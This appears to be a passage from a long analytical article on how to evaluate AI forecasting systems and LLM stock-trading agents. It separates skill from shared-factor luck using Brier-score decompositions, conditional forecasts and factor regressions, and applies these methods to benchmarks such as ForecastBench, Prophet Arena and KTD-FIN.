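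On the 56 common questions, Vaticinus Research found that superforecasters added 0.087 nats more than the models did, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.177. Five election questions correlated at r = 0.3 would widen that interval enough to include zero. In Dominus' analysis, seven such questions would widen the interval for the superforecasters' lead over the market price enough to include zero. Superforecasters who favored the eventual winner more than the market did would have gained on all of those questions at once.

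Superforecasters earned the title with good results on many earlier questions, so skill is still a more plausible explanation than luck. But this round is weaker evidence of skill than it appears from the 75-to-1 ratio between humans and models.

### AI systems reported to add to the price

The best evidence that AI can add information to the market price comes from systems that do their own research. *AIA Forecaster* describes a system in which several agents search the news separately and a supervising agent investigates their disagreements. By contrast, Prophet Arena, a benchmark based on the event-betting exchange Kalshi, gives every model the same news and the current prices. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on this benchmark.

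| System and test | Questions | System's Brier score | Price's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster, heavily traded markets, April–May 2025 | 322 markets, five dates each | 0.126 | 0.111 |
| AIA Forecaster, ForecastBench, July 2024 | 76 | 0.075 | 0.097 |
| AIA Forecaster, live markets, August 2025 | 64 | 0.100 | 0.111 |
| GPT-5, Prophet Arena, to October 2025 | 1,367 events | 0.184 | 0.187 |

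In the first test, the weight of 0.33 has a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.47, so the system seems to add something to the market price. But the 1,610 forecasts cover only 322 markets. If the bootstrap drew forecasts one at a time, a correlation of 0.37 between the results for the same market would be enough to extend the interval to zero. The true correlation could easily be that high, since all five forecasts for a market have the same outcome. All the markets also resolved within the same seven weeks, and most concerned politics or the economy. President Trump announced tariffs on most US imports on the first day of that period, and this probably affected many of the markets.

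The second test gives the system a weight of 0.87, but it uses the July 2024 round again, so the election affects this result too. The system had also seen the market price, since its score of 0.075 is the one *AIA Forecaster* reports for the version with the price in its prompt. The forecast therefore already contained the market's information, and the high weight does not show that the market had little to add. The version without the price scored 0.085, which still beat the market's 0.097 and is stronger evidence that the system had independent information.

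Both of these tests took place after the events, so search results could have revealed some of the answers. *AIA Forecaster* estimates that 1.65% of search results did. Setting the forecasts to 50% on the most suspicious ForecastBench questions changed the Brier score by less than 1%. The live test rules out such leaks, and the system did not see the market prices during it. It came out ahead again, but 64 markets that all closed within eleven days are too few to distinguish it from the market.

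For GPT-5, Yang and colleagues report a margin of error of ±0.006 on each of the two Brier scores. These separate margins can't show whether GPT-5 beat the price. That requires a margin of error on the difference between the scores. Shared factors matter less here than in ForecastBench, because 76% of the events were in sports, and one match seldom affects another in a different league.

The time left before an event resolved mattered more. Several models were more accurate than the price long before resolution, but the price became more accurate than they were as resolution approached, because traders reacted faster to news. An average over all dates combines early forecasts, which may add something to the price, with late ones, which do not.

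Prophet Arena also bets an imaginary dollar on each market, choosing "Yes" if the model's probability is above the price and "No" otherwise. GPT-5 had the highest return of the five models that Yang and colleagues highlight, but it got back only 94 cents per dollar. A small lead in Brier score may not cover the cost of trading. Such returns can also depend on a few long shots. The University of Chicago's *Breaking new ground in machine learning and AI* reports that OpenAI's o3-mini gave Toronto's football club a 30% chance of winning when the market price was 11%. Toronto won, and the bet returned nine times the stake, enough to pay for eight losing bets.

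Newer entrants report better results. *Prediction Market Betting*, a page by Lightning Rod, which sells forecasting models, reports that the company's Foresight V3 ranks first on Prophet Arena, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. It also reports that another of the company's models, Foresight-32B, made a simulated profit on 251 live Polymarket questions, with a Brier score of 0.199 against 0.207 for GPT-5. Beating GPT-5 does not show that the model beat the market price. The simulated profit is more relevant to that question, but it is based on few questions.

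### Interest rate decisions

In the Financial Times test on Federal Reserve decisions, the AI system only matched the market. According to Good Judgment, the system wrote in its explanations that it had relied heavily on trackers of market prices, including Polymarket's. Its result is therefore much like GPT-4.5's on ForecastBench. A system that reads the market price will probably match it, so the test shows little about what the system could add.

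The superforecasters were 30% more accurate than futures markets in 2024 and 2025, a period with 16 scheduled Federal Reserve decisions, according to a Financial Times analysis quoted in Good Judgment's *Alternative data*. Good Judgment's *Monetary Policy Radar* quotes the newspaper as saying that the superforecasters had also beaten the market in 2023. The Federal Reserve was still raising rates in 2023 and was cutting them by late 2024, so a simple lean towards higher or lower rates would not have worked in both periods.

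Consistently being more confident than the market could have worked in both. *Kalshi maintains a 'perfect forecast record' in predicting Fed rate decisions* (Angelo, 2026) reports on a study of that exchange's forecasts. When the market's favorite keeps winning, anyone can beat the price by moving every forecast closer to certainty. Suppose the market gives the favorite a 92% chance before each of 14 decisions, and that this is exactly right. The favorite then has a 31% chance of winning all 14. If it does, a forecaster that always says 100% beats the market every time and gains 0.083 nats per decision, about as much as the superforecasters added on ForecastBench, but if the favorite loses even once, that forecaster gets a log score of minus infinity.

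This habit would not raise the likelihood gain, because the price-only regression can also make the prices more extreme. A better test is a decision on which the market moved sharply in the wrong direction. Good Judgment gives an example from March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and futures prices swung towards an end to rate increases. Its superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, and the Federal Reserve raised rates again. Greater confidence in the market's favorite cannot explain their success, but this is only one episode, and Good Judgment chose it.

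## Splitting a forecast score into lean and selection

A forecaster can beat the market price, or any other baseline, because its forecasts leaned the right way overall for the period or because it distinguished the questions that would resolve yes from those that would resolve no. If the evaluator uses the Brier score, a short calculation separates the two effects.

### The formula

Let b be the baseline probability for a question, f the forecast and y the outcome (1 or 0). Write d = f − b for the forecaster's departure from the baseline and u = y − b for the surprise. The baseline's Brier score is u² and the forecaster's is (d − u)², so the forecaster's gain over the baseline is

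u² − (d − u)² = 2du − d².

On the student loan question, a baseline of 55% and a forecast of 80% give d = 0.25 and u = 0.45. The gain is 2 × 0.25 × 0.45 − 0.25² = 0.1625, which equals the baseline's Brier score of 0.2025 minus the forecast's 0.04. MacKay derives the same identity for a baseline equal to the historical frequency, and compares d² to a stake and du to a payoff. Because d² is subtracted whatever the outcome, the forecast beats the baseline only if the surprise u has the same sign as the departure d.

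The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance. Over many questions, therefore,

average gain = 2 × mean(d) × mean(u) + 2 × cov(d, u) − mean(d²).

The average departure, mean(d), is the forecaster's lean, and mean(u) is the common surprise, the amount by which "Yes" was more frequent than the baseline implied. Their product is positive when the lean and the common surprise have the same sign. The covariance measures selection, because it is positive only if the forecaster tended to go higher, relative to the baseline, on the questions where u was higher. The last term is the penalty for departing from the baseline in either direction.

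Adding 2 × mean(d) × mean(u) to the average Brier score removes the lean's payoff and gives a *factor-adjusted Brier score*.

Suppose the baseline is 50% on every question and 70% of the questions resolve "Yes". Forecaster A gives 60% on every question. Forecaster B gives 60% on half of the questions and 40% on the other half. In B's first half, 80% of the questions resolve "Yes", and in its second half, 60% do. In a mirrored period, 30% of all the questions resolve "Yes", with 40% in B's first half and 20% in its second.

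| Forecaster and period | Lean × surprise, doubled | Covariance, doubled | Cost of departures | Brier score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 70% "Yes" | +0.04 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| B, 70% "Yes" | 0 | +0.02 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| A, 30% "Yes" | −0.04 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| B, 30% "Yes" | 0 | +0.02 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

A wins the first period by 0.02 and loses the second by 0.06. Over both periods, B has the better average score, 0.24 against A's 0.26. The adjusted scores already match these averages after the first period, when A still leads the leaderboard.

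They do so only because 50% was the right baseline on average. If 60% of such questions resolved "Yes" in the long run, A's lean would be a correction that kept improving its score, and the adjustment would wrongly treat it as luck. The baseline can also hide a forecaster's lean if it leans the same way. Spiro found that language models' biases in different categories of question had a correlation of 0.87 with those of human forecasters before ChatGPT, though with only five categories, the 95% interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.99. If models inherit human leans, a baseline taken from a human crowd will make them look neutral.

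### Giving each question a direction

The formula works only if the evaluator measures lean in the direction the factor pushes each question. Suppose half of A's questions ask whether a stock will fall, and A gives each of those a 40% probability. If 70% of the stocks rise, the departures and the surprises both average zero, and the covariance is 0.02. The formula would credit A's whole payoff of 0.04 to selection, even though A gave every stock the same chance of rising.

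Reversing the signs of both d and u on every question that the factor pushes towards "No" fixes this. The product du does not change, so the total gain stays the same, but A's lean returns to +0.1 and the 0.04 moves back from the selection term to the lean term.

When a factor moves some questions much more than others, the evaluator needs the size of each effect as well as its sign, and can get both from conditional forecasts collected beforehand. Let e be the conditional forecast for the branch that occurred, minus the baseline. For student loans after a Republican win, e = 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25. The part of the gain that comes from exposure is 2 × mean(de), and the rest of the payoff comes from what happened within that branch. A forecaster that gave 80% to many questions like this one (d = 0.25) would gain 0.125 per question from exposure if the Republicans won and lose 0.125 if the Democrats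 won. This version does not estimate the surprise from the outcomes, so it also works for small groups of questions, but its accuracy depends on the conditional forecasts.

### Bias, information and noise

The split is closely related to a decomposition that Yates published in 1982. As Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, writes it,

Brier score = var(f) + var(y) − 2 × cov(f, y) + (mean(f) − mean(y))².

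If the baseline is the same for every question, the variance of f equals the variance of d, and the covariance of f and y equals that of d and u. The last term, the squared bias, contains the product of lean and surprise. In the first period, A's squared bias is (0.6 − 0.7)² = 0.01 and B's is (0.5 − 0.7)² = 0.04. B looks more biased because this decomposition measures bias against what happened, not against what anyone could have expected. Adding a baseline separates the forecaster's lean from the period's surprise.

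The covariance and the variance can also be interpreted in terms of information and noise. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) introduces its model with a game in which a researcher flips a fair coin twice and a forecaster gives the probability of two heads. Without any information, the right answer is 25%. A forecaster that learns the first flip answers 50% after heads and 0% after tails. The variance of its forecasts and their covariance with the outcome are both 0.0625. Another forecaster learns the results of two flips, one of them unrelated to the game, and treats both as relevant. It answers 100% after two heads and 0% otherwise. The covariance is still 0.0625, but the variance is 0.1875. The paper calls the covariance *partial information* and the excess of the variance over it, here 0.125, *noise*.

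On this scale, a forecaster with no lean gains its information minus its noise, since 2 × cov − var = cov − (var − cov). The first forecaster in the game beats the constant 25% by 0.0625, and the second loses to it by the same amount. B has information of 0.01. It has no noise because 60% and 40% are the best possible forecasts for someone who can tell the two halves apart but does not know which period is coming.

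The full model estimates bias, information and noise from hidden, normally distributed variables instead of the probabilities. It measures bias relative to a base rate, and if the evaluator takes that rate from one period's outcomes, A will again look less biased than B.

### Several factors at once

A real question set depends on several factors, and a forecaster can lean towards one and away from another, so the evaluator should apply the formula within each cluster. In this invented example, one forecaster answers 50 questions in each of four clusters. The last column shows the gain left after subtracting the lean's contribution.

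| Cluster | Common surprise | Lean | Payoff from lean | Total gain | Adjusted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election | +0.20 | +0.15 | +0.060 | +0.045 | −0.015 |
| Stocks | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.020 | +0.020 | 0 |
| Hurricanes | −0.15 | +0.10 | −0.030 | −0.025 | +0.005 |
| Interest rates | +0.05 | −0.10 | −0.010 | 0 | +0.010 |
| Average | | | +0.010 | +0.010 | 0 |

The forecaster beats the baseline by 0.010, and all of that gain comes from its leans. Pooling the 200 questions would make part of this gain look like selection. The average lean is 0.0625 and the average surprise is 0.05, so the pooled formula attributes only 0.006 to the lean and leaves the other 0.004 in the covariance.

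In general terms, the model behind the table is

score = forecaster effect + question effect + exposure × factor + error.

For the Brier score, where lower is better, the exposure is −2 times the lean and the factor is the common surprise. *Theory and methods of panel data models with interactive effects* (2014) gives an economic example with the same structure, in which shocks such as financial crises hit all countries at once but each country responds by a different amount.

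Economists usually have to estimate the exposures from the results, which takes many periods. With forecasts, the evaluator can calculate each lean before any question resolves, because it depends only on the forecasts and the baseline. This helps greatly when the factor has taken only one value, because the evaluator then cannot separate exposure from skill using the scores alone.

Statistical analysis of a table of scores also can't determine what a shared pattern means. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applies factor analysis to language models' results on many benchmarks and interprets the variation that tasks share as a common ability, as psychologists have long done. That is reasonable when the right answers are fixed, but in a forecasting contest, a group of models that all expected the same election result would produce a similar pattern.

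### Why subtracting difficulty leaves the exposure

The difficulty adjustments described earlier have no exposure term. In ForecastBench's formula, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives it, neither the question's difficulty nor the average difficulty depends on the forecaster. Both therefore cancel when two forecasters have answered the same questions, leaving

difference in skill + (difference in exposure) × factor + error.

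In the first period of the example, A and B average 0.23. Subtracting that average leaves A at −0.01 and B at +0.01, so A still leads by 0.02. The question effect captures only the average forecaster's exposure, which would be enough if everyone leaned equally. The additive model is the special case in which everyone does. *Fixed T Estimation of Linear Panel Data Models with Interactive Fixed Effects* (2021) describes models with an exposure term as a generalization of additive models.

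An additive adjustment can account for most of the variance in scores and still miss large effects of exposure. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) analyzed the Brier scores of seven models and attributed 85.2% of the variance to the question and 0.5% to the model. The remaining 14.3%, nearly thirty times the models' share, includes ordinary noise but also every case in which a factor helped one model more than another. The 0.5% is a rough estimate because it comes from only seven models.

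### Scoring conditional forecasts

An evaluator can keep the factor out of the scores by asking for conditional forecasts. Before the election, the forecaster gives three probabilities: that collections resume if the Republicans win, that they resume if the Democrats win, and that the Republicans win. If the Republicans win, the evaluator scores the first forecast against what happened to collections, discards the second, and scores the third once, as a question about the election. Alexander describes conditional prediction markets that do much the same by refunding bets if the condition fails.

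Under a proper scoring rule, honesty remains the best policy. The forecaster's answer for a branch counts only if that branch occurs, and the answer cannot affect whether it does. The log score shows the bookkeeping most clearly, since

ln P(Republicans win and collections resume) = ln P(Republicans win) + ln P(collections resume if Republicans win).

If a hundred questions are about the election's consequences, the right-hand side has a hundred conditional terms but only one term for the election itself.

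Suppose all hundred questions are like the student loan question, with an 80% chance of yes after a Republican win and a 30% chance after a Democratic one. Suppose also that each party is equally likely to win. Two forecasters would give the same conditional forecasts but disagree about the election. One answers 55% on every question. The other is 99% sure of a Republican win and answers 80%. The table shows the confident forecaster's expected lead in total log score.

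| What the evaluator scores | Republicans win | Democrats win |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary forecasts | +13.8 | −45.5 |
| 100 conditional forecasts, on the branch that occurred | 0 | 0 |
| The election forecast, once | +0.7 | −3.9 |

The confident forecaster still gets credit for being right about the election, but it gets it once.

The condition has to be part of the question when the forecaster answers. Taking ordinary forecasts and later scoring only the cases in which an extreme event such as a crisis occurred favors forecasters who overstate its probability, including those who always predict it. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Lerch and others on this problem. Evaluators also learn very little about forecasts for unlikely branches, because a branch with a 5% chance gets scored only about once in twenty draws.

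Researchers can test every branch in a simulated world. Lee and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago had computer players play eight games of FreeCiv, a strategy game about rival civilizations, up to turn 60. They then continued each game 1,000 times with different random seeds. They found the true probability of Y given X by counting how often Y happened in the continuations where X happened. They gave 24 language models a written report on each game, asked for forecasts, revealed one true fact about what came next, and asked again.

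The models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time when the fact shifted the true probability by more than five percentage points. But they moved them by the wrong amounts, and on average the revised forecasts were no better than the originals. The revised forecasts' mean squared distance from the true conditional probability was 0.119, compared with 0.064 for a baseline that ignored the fact and used average rates from the other games. No model beat that baseline.

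The models' ordinary forecasts about FreeCiv were poor too, and Lee and colleagues ran most models at their lowest reasoning settings, so this result doesn't measure the best current systems can do. It is still a good reason to check a model's conditional forecasts before using them to measure its exposure. Alexander reports that the institute's experts think AI systems are still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and that a new benchmarking experiment should measure this better within a few months.

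### Whether calling the factor is skill

The main objection to this approach is that foreseeing the factor is itself a skill, perhaps the most valuable one. Someone who had good reasons in September 2024 to expect a Republican win knew the most important thing about American politics in 2025. A government or an investor would rather have that forecaster than one that can rank a hundred minor questions but has no view on the election. Removing the lean's contribution from the score seems to discard the skill they most want.

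A lean can reflect skill, as the objection says, but a view on the election is one forecast, however many questions the evaluator derives from it, so it should count once per draw of the factor. The evaluator can keep the payoff from the lean in a separate column, with a standard error based on the number of factors instead of the number of questions. In the table of four clusters, the payoffs of +0.060, +0.020, −0.030 and −0.010 average 0.010, with a standard error of 0.020. The forecaster may be good at predicting factors, but four predictions provide almost no evidence of it, and adding 50 questions to each cluster would not help.

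The same limit appears in economic statistics. *When Does N Buy Precision?* (2026) considers units that respond differently to an unmeasured shock. The error from that shock shrinks only as the number of periods grows, however many units there are. Additional units become useful again if the analyst can observe the shock and includes its interaction with the units' characteristics. This is a reason for evaluators to name the factors. The election result is public, and once it is in the calculation, the remaining questions can provide evidence about selection.

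Showing that a forecaster can predict factors takes a long time. Suppose each factor has two equally likely outcomes, and a forecaster leans the right way 75% of the time. An evaluator needs about 29 draws for an 80% chance of distinguishing the forecaster from a guesser at the usual 5% level. If the forecaster is right 60% of the time, the evaluator needs about 194. Twenty-nine presidential elections would take over a century, so the evaluator has to combine predictions on different factors, such as elections, central bank decisions and hurricane seasons, and make sure that these factors are not linked to each other.

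A client who cares most about the election can give that question more weight in the total score, but the extra weight adds no evidence about whether the forecaster knew the answer.

### Choosing the factors in advance

The adjustment gives the evaluator a lot of freedom. In the example with A and B, suppose the evaluator decides after the first period that B's two halves were two clusters with separate factors. B's lean is then +0.1 in a cluster with a common surprise of +0.3, and −0.1 in a cluster with a common surprise of +0.1. The doubled products are +0.06 and −0.02, which average 0.02, so B's adjusted score rises from 0.24 to 0.26, the same as A's. The adjustment now counts all of B's skill as exposure, and the evaluator can't tell from the first period's results that this is wrong. The error shows up only in the second period, when B's supposed luck repeats.

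Dividing questions into clusters that are too small counts some skill as lean. If the m questions in a cluster share no common factor, the product of the average departure and the average surprise still contains about 1/m of the payoff from selection, so in clusters of five the adjustment would remove about a fifth of it. Multiplying the covariance by m/(m − 1) corrects this on average. A cluster with one question has no covariance to correct, so its whole payoff counts as lean. Leaving out a real factor has the opposite effect and counts luck as selection.

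The safeguard is to publish the choices before the questions resolve: the baseline, the list of factors, the direction in which each factor pushes each question, and the formula. Studies of human forecasters already do this with their accuracy measures. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) registered two measures in advance, one of which subtracts the Brier score of the crowd's median forecast at the time. An evaluator can use the previous round's results to choose the factors, but not the new round's scores.

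Any list of factors will leave some out, as a list made in 2019 would have left out a pandemic. The evaluator can add a missing factor afterwards, but should apply it to every forecaster and publish the results with and without it. If the ranking stays the same under several reasonable lists, the choice of list matters little.

### Uses on AI forecasters

Published evaluations of AI forecasters rarely include this kind of adjustment. Paleka and colleagues, who described the election problem, recommend testing over several separate periods and point to the risk-adjusted returns used in finance, but do not propose an adjusted forecast score.

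The closest example is probably *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), a study by Lightning Rod, which sells forecasting models, with Satopää and the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. The team trained five versions of one open-weight OpenAI model, rewarding each with a different proper scoring rule, and tested them on 965 questions about events in the news. They then used the model of bias, information and noise to explain how each version improved on the original.

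| Reward used in training | Brier score | Improvement from less bias | From more information | From less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | – | – | – |
| Log score | 0.165 | 6.1% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 5.8% | 3.7% | 0.4% |

The percentages are the fitted model's estimates, expressed as shares of the untrained model's Brier score. The two trained versions have almost the same score, but the one trained on the Brier score appears to have gained nearly three times as much information. A leaderboard would not show this difference. Turtel and colleagues found a difference in the same direction when they repeated the training with three seeds.

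In both versions, more than half of the improvement came from less bias. An improvement of 5.8% is about what a forecaster would gain by correcting probabilities that were all ten percentage points too high. The trained models gave low probabilities much more often, and only 28.5% of the test questions resolved "Yes". The training questions had almost the same share, 27.0%, so the test can't show how the correction would perform in a period when more questions resolved "Yes". The correction is a single adjustment applied to many questions, like the tilt toward "No" that would have helped on Bosse and colleagues' questions.

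The information component can also include luck, because the model has no term for a shared factor and Turtel and colleagues resampled the questions one at a time. One of their questions was whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a ceasefire before March 2026. If the war continued, a version that gave a low probability to every question that depended on a ceasefire would have scored better on all of them, and the model would have counted this single correct prediction as information about each question.

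## Splitting a trading agent's return into exposure and selection

A trading agent usually gives no probabilities to compare with a baseline, so the evaluator has to infer its exposure from its returns or holdings. If the agent's account tends to rise by 0.8% on days when the market rises by 1%, the agent has a market beta of about 0.8. Analysts remove the effect of such exposure in two main ways, one using only the agent's daily returns and the other also using a record of its holdings.

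### Regression on factor returns

With daily returns alone, the evaluator fits a *time-series regression*:

agent's return − T-bill return = alpha + b₁ × market + b₂ × size + b₃ × growth + b₄ × momentum + error.

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) applies this regression to agents that trade large US stocks. T-bills are short-term US government debt with almost no risk. The market factor is the return of a fund that tracks the S&P 500, minus the T-bill return. Size is the return of small companies minus that of the S&P 500 fund, and growth is the return of the Nasdaq 100 minus that of the same fund. For momentum, Wang ranks the stocks by their return from six months ago to one month ago, then subtracts the return of the worst third from that of the best third. The coefficients b₁ to b₄ are the agent's betas. Alpha is the average daily return that the betas don't explain,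 usually multiplied by 252, the number of trading days in a year, to give a yearly figure.

In 2022 the S&P 500 fund lost 18.6%. A portfolio that started the year with half its money in that fund and half in T-bills lost about 9.3% before interest on the bills. It beat the fund by more than nine points without any skill in selection. Its market beta was about 0.5 and its alpha about zero.

An agent can also beat a rising market without selecting investments well. In this invented example, the agent beat T-bills by 13 percentage points over a year, and the market beat them by 12.

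| Factor | Agent's beta | Factor's return | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.8 | +12% | +9.6 |
| Size | −0.2 | −3% | +0.6 |
| Growth | 0.4 | +6% | +2.4 |
| Momentum | 0.2 | +7% | +1.4 |
| Total | | | +14.0 |

A mix of index funds with the same betas would have earned 14%, so the agent's alpha is −1%.

A regression measures beta much more precisely than alpha. The standard error of a yearly alpha is roughly the annual standard deviation of the error term divided by the square root of the number of years. In Wang's runs, which last about a year, this standard error is typically 7.2 points, so an alpha would have to be about 14% a year to be significant. If an agent with the same variability had a true alpha of 3% a year, an evaluator would need about 45 years of returns for an 80% chance of detecting it. Recording returns daily instead of monthly makes the beta estimate more precise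 but hardly improves the alpha estimate, because the precision of alpha depends on the length of the record. If the market's annual standard deviation is 16%, one year of daily returns gives a market beta with a standard error of about 0.03.

### Regression across stocks

A *cross-sectional regression* works on one day at a time and uses every stock the agent could have bought:

stock's return = common return + sum over styles of (stock's exposure × style's return) + residual.

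A style is a measurable characteristic of a stock, such as how much its price has fluctuated over the past 60 days. The evaluator calculates each stock's exposures from earlier data and rescales them so that the average stock has an exposure of zero and a stock one standard deviation above average has an exposure of one. The regression then estimates the common return and the style returns for that day.

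Here are four invented stocks and one style, volatility. The common return is 0.5% and the style's return is 1.5%.

| Stock | Exposure to volatility | Return | Common | Style | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 3% | 0.5 | +1.5 | +1 |
| B | +1 | 1% | 0.5 | +1.5 | −1 |
| C | −1 | 0% | 0.5 | −1.5 | +1 |
| D | −1 | −2% | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |

Weighting each column by the agent's holdings splits its return for the day:

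portfolio return = common part + style part + selection.

An agent with half its money in A and half in B earns 2%, of which 0.5 percentage points are common return, 1.5 are style and none are selection. An agent that holds A and C earns only 1.5%, but its style exposures cancel and 1.0 percentage point is selection, because it picked the better stock of each kind. Adding up the daily figures gives the split for the whole test.

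*Semiparametric Conditional Factor Models in Asset Pricing* (2021) explains that when the exposures average zero, the common return equals the return of a portfolio with the same amount invested in every stock. This is not quite the return of a market index, because most indexes give large companies more weight.

### When to use each regression

The time-series regression suits an agent whose holdings are secret, or one that trades many kinds of asset, because the evaluator needs only the agent's returns and those of a few factors. But it estimates one fixed beta per factor for the whole period, and the evaluator can include only a few factors if the record is short.

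For an agent that trades often and keeps a record of its holdings, the cross-sectional regression is usually better. It allows exposures to change every day, and 300 stocks provide enough observations for many factors. It also separates overlapping styles. In *Factor Modeling*, Jacobs and Levy (2021) give the example of stocks that are cheap relative to earnings, which are often also small or in industries such as utilities. A simple comparison of cheap and expensive stocks mixes these effects, while a joint regression estimates each with the others held constant.

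Jacobs and Levy run an investment firm and have promoted the cross-sectional approach since the 1980s, so they are not neutral. But Fama and French, the economists best known for the time-series approach, reached a similar conclusion. In *Comparing Cross-Section and Time-Series Factor Models* (2020), they found that factors estimated across stocks described average returns better than their own earlier factors did, even with fixed exposures. They were explaining portfolio returns in general, so their result is only indirect evidence about how best to judge an agent.

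### How KTD-FIN hides names and dates

*From Knowing to Doing* applies the cross-sectional method in KTD-FIN, a benchmark from May 2026. Ten language-model agents traded the stocks in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, from January 2024 to 10 April 2026 (548 trading days). Each started with one million yuan and could not bet on falling prices. The agents' six research tools supplied prices, trading volumes and figures derived from them, but no news or company accounts. Orders went through at the next day's opening price, with a cost of 0.05% on purchases and 0.15% on sales.

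A language model may remember how these stocks performed, so the benchmark replaces company codes with aliases such as asset_0042 and dates with day numbers. When an agent calls a tool, the software translates the aliases into real codes, then translates the codes back before returning the result. The meaning of each alias stays fixed during a run but changes between runs.

Names alone can lead a model to trade. When Step-3.5-Flash was given a list of stocks without prices, it bought some if the list showed their real codes but stayed in cash if it showed aliases. When it was also given prices, it described one purchase as a "liquor leader" after seeing the real codes, but cited only figures such as recent returns and volatility after seeing aliases.

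To test the masking, the researchers gave ten models 200 masked records and asked them to identify the stock and the date. The best models named the right stock 3.0% of the time, against 0.3% for random guessing, and had it among their top five guesses up to 10.2% of the time, against 1.4%. No model identified both the stock within five guesses and the date within seven trading days more than 1.5% of the time. The masking therefore hides most identities, but not all. An agent that trades for 548 days also sees far more than one record and might recognize a famous rally from the pattern of prices.

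Hiding identities had only a modest effect on returns. The researchers ran GPT-5.5, Doubao-Seed-2.0 and Claude Opus 4.7 with real and masked identities over ten windows of about 43 trading days each. Median returns were 1.0 to 1.3 points higher with real identities. Memory may not explain the whole difference, because Claude traded over three times as much when identities were masked, which would cost about 0.9 points per window.

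### The leaderboard and the attribution

The attribution uses nine styles, all based on past prices and trading volume. The table shows each agent's total return beside its three parts, in percentage points. Buying and holding the index returned 36.9%.

| Agent | Total return | Common | Style | Selection | Sum of parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +85.3 | +41.8 | +29.2 | −0.7 | +70.3 |
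| GPT-5.5 | +61.3 | +40.0 | +11.8 | −14.9 | +36.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | +61.0 | +42.5 | +15.5 | −4.7 | +53.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +58.8 | +35.0 | +16.6 | +0.2 | +51.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | +56.3 | +29.6 | +26.4 | −7.4 | +48.6 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | +21.9 | +29.5 | +17.5 | −13.7 | +33.3 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | +8.3 | +38.3 | +23.6 | −38.5 | +23.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +1.4 | +38.5 | +23.1 | −43.0 | +18.6 |
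| GLM-5.1 | −3.6 | +39.5 | +27.5 | −61.9 | +5.1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2 | +32.1 | +22.0 | −77.8 | −23.7 |

Five agents beat the index on total return, but only Claude Opus 4.7 had selection above zero, at just 0.2 points. GPT-5.5 came second on total return and sixth on selection.

*From Knowing to Doing* concludes that market and style exposure largely explain the agents' returns. This conclusion is right about why most of them made money, since exposure added 58 points on average and selection subtracted 26.

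It is wrong about why some agents did much better than others, as the paper notes in its discussion. Exposure ranged only from 47 to 71 points, while selection ranged from +0.2 to −77.8. Selection accounts for about 97% of the variation between agents, calculated as the covariance between selection and the sum of the parts, divided by the variance of that sum.

But the 97% comes mostly from the bottom four agents, which finished there because of bad selection. Among the five that beat the index, exposure accounts for about 59% of the variation. Qwen's lead over Claude comes entirely from exposure, which gave Qwen 19.4 more points, while Qwen's selection was 0.9 points worse.

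The small differences in selection among the top agents are weak evidence that some are more skilled. The paper gives no standard errors for selection, but if these agents' unexplained returns varied as much as those of Wang's agents, the standard error over 548 days would be about 11 points. The top six agents, whose selection ranges from +0.2 to −14.9, could easily be equally good. Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1 are probably too far below zero for chance to explain.

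Selection near zero can also mean that an agent did little stock picking. The paper reports the sum of squared portfolio weights, which was 0.005 for Qwen and 0.004 for Doubao. A fully invested portfolio would have these values if it were split equally among 200 or 250 stocks, respectively. If these two agents kept little cash, they owned nearly the whole index, and the stocks' residuals would have mostly cancelled out.

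### The trained models

The benchmark also included 18 conventional machine-learning models trained on Chinese stock data up to 2022. Their returns ranged from +22.7% to +86.6%, and 14 of the 18 beat the index. The best barely beat Qwen, but its largest fall from a peak was 7.4%, compared with 24.5% for Qwen.

These 14 successes are not independent, because all the models used the same nine inputs, and 15 of the 18 had style exposures with the same signs on all nine styles. They mostly held low-volatility stocks that had been rising steadily, whereas the language-model agents tended to hold volatile stocks with strong recent gains.

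The paper does not split the trained models' returns, so we don't know whether any of them had positive selection. A split might also be unfair to them, because their nine inputs are the same nine characteristics that the attribution treats as styles. If a simple linear model had learned which characteristics would be profitable, most of its gain would count as style rather than selection.

### Why the two sets of returns differ

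GPT-5.5's total return is +61.3%, but its parts add up to only +36.9 (the match with the index's return is probably a coincidence). *From Knowing to Doing* does not explain the gap, but two differences between the columns probably contribute to it.

The total return compounds, while the parts appear to be sums of daily returns. A gain of 10% followed by another 10% compounds to 21% but adds up to 20%. Fluctuations work in the other direction, since a gain of 50% followed by a loss of 50% adds up to zero but leaves the investor with a loss of 25%. If S is the sum of the daily returns and V is their variance over the whole period, the compounded return R satisfies approximately

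ln(1 + R) = S − V/2.

The paper also reports each agent's *Sharpe ratio*, its average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns, which gives a second equation for S and V. Solving the two equations gives a sum of about 71 for Qwen and 53 for Claude, close to the 70.3 and 51.8 in the table. For GPT-5.5 the sum is about 55, so summing explains only 6 of the 24 missing points.

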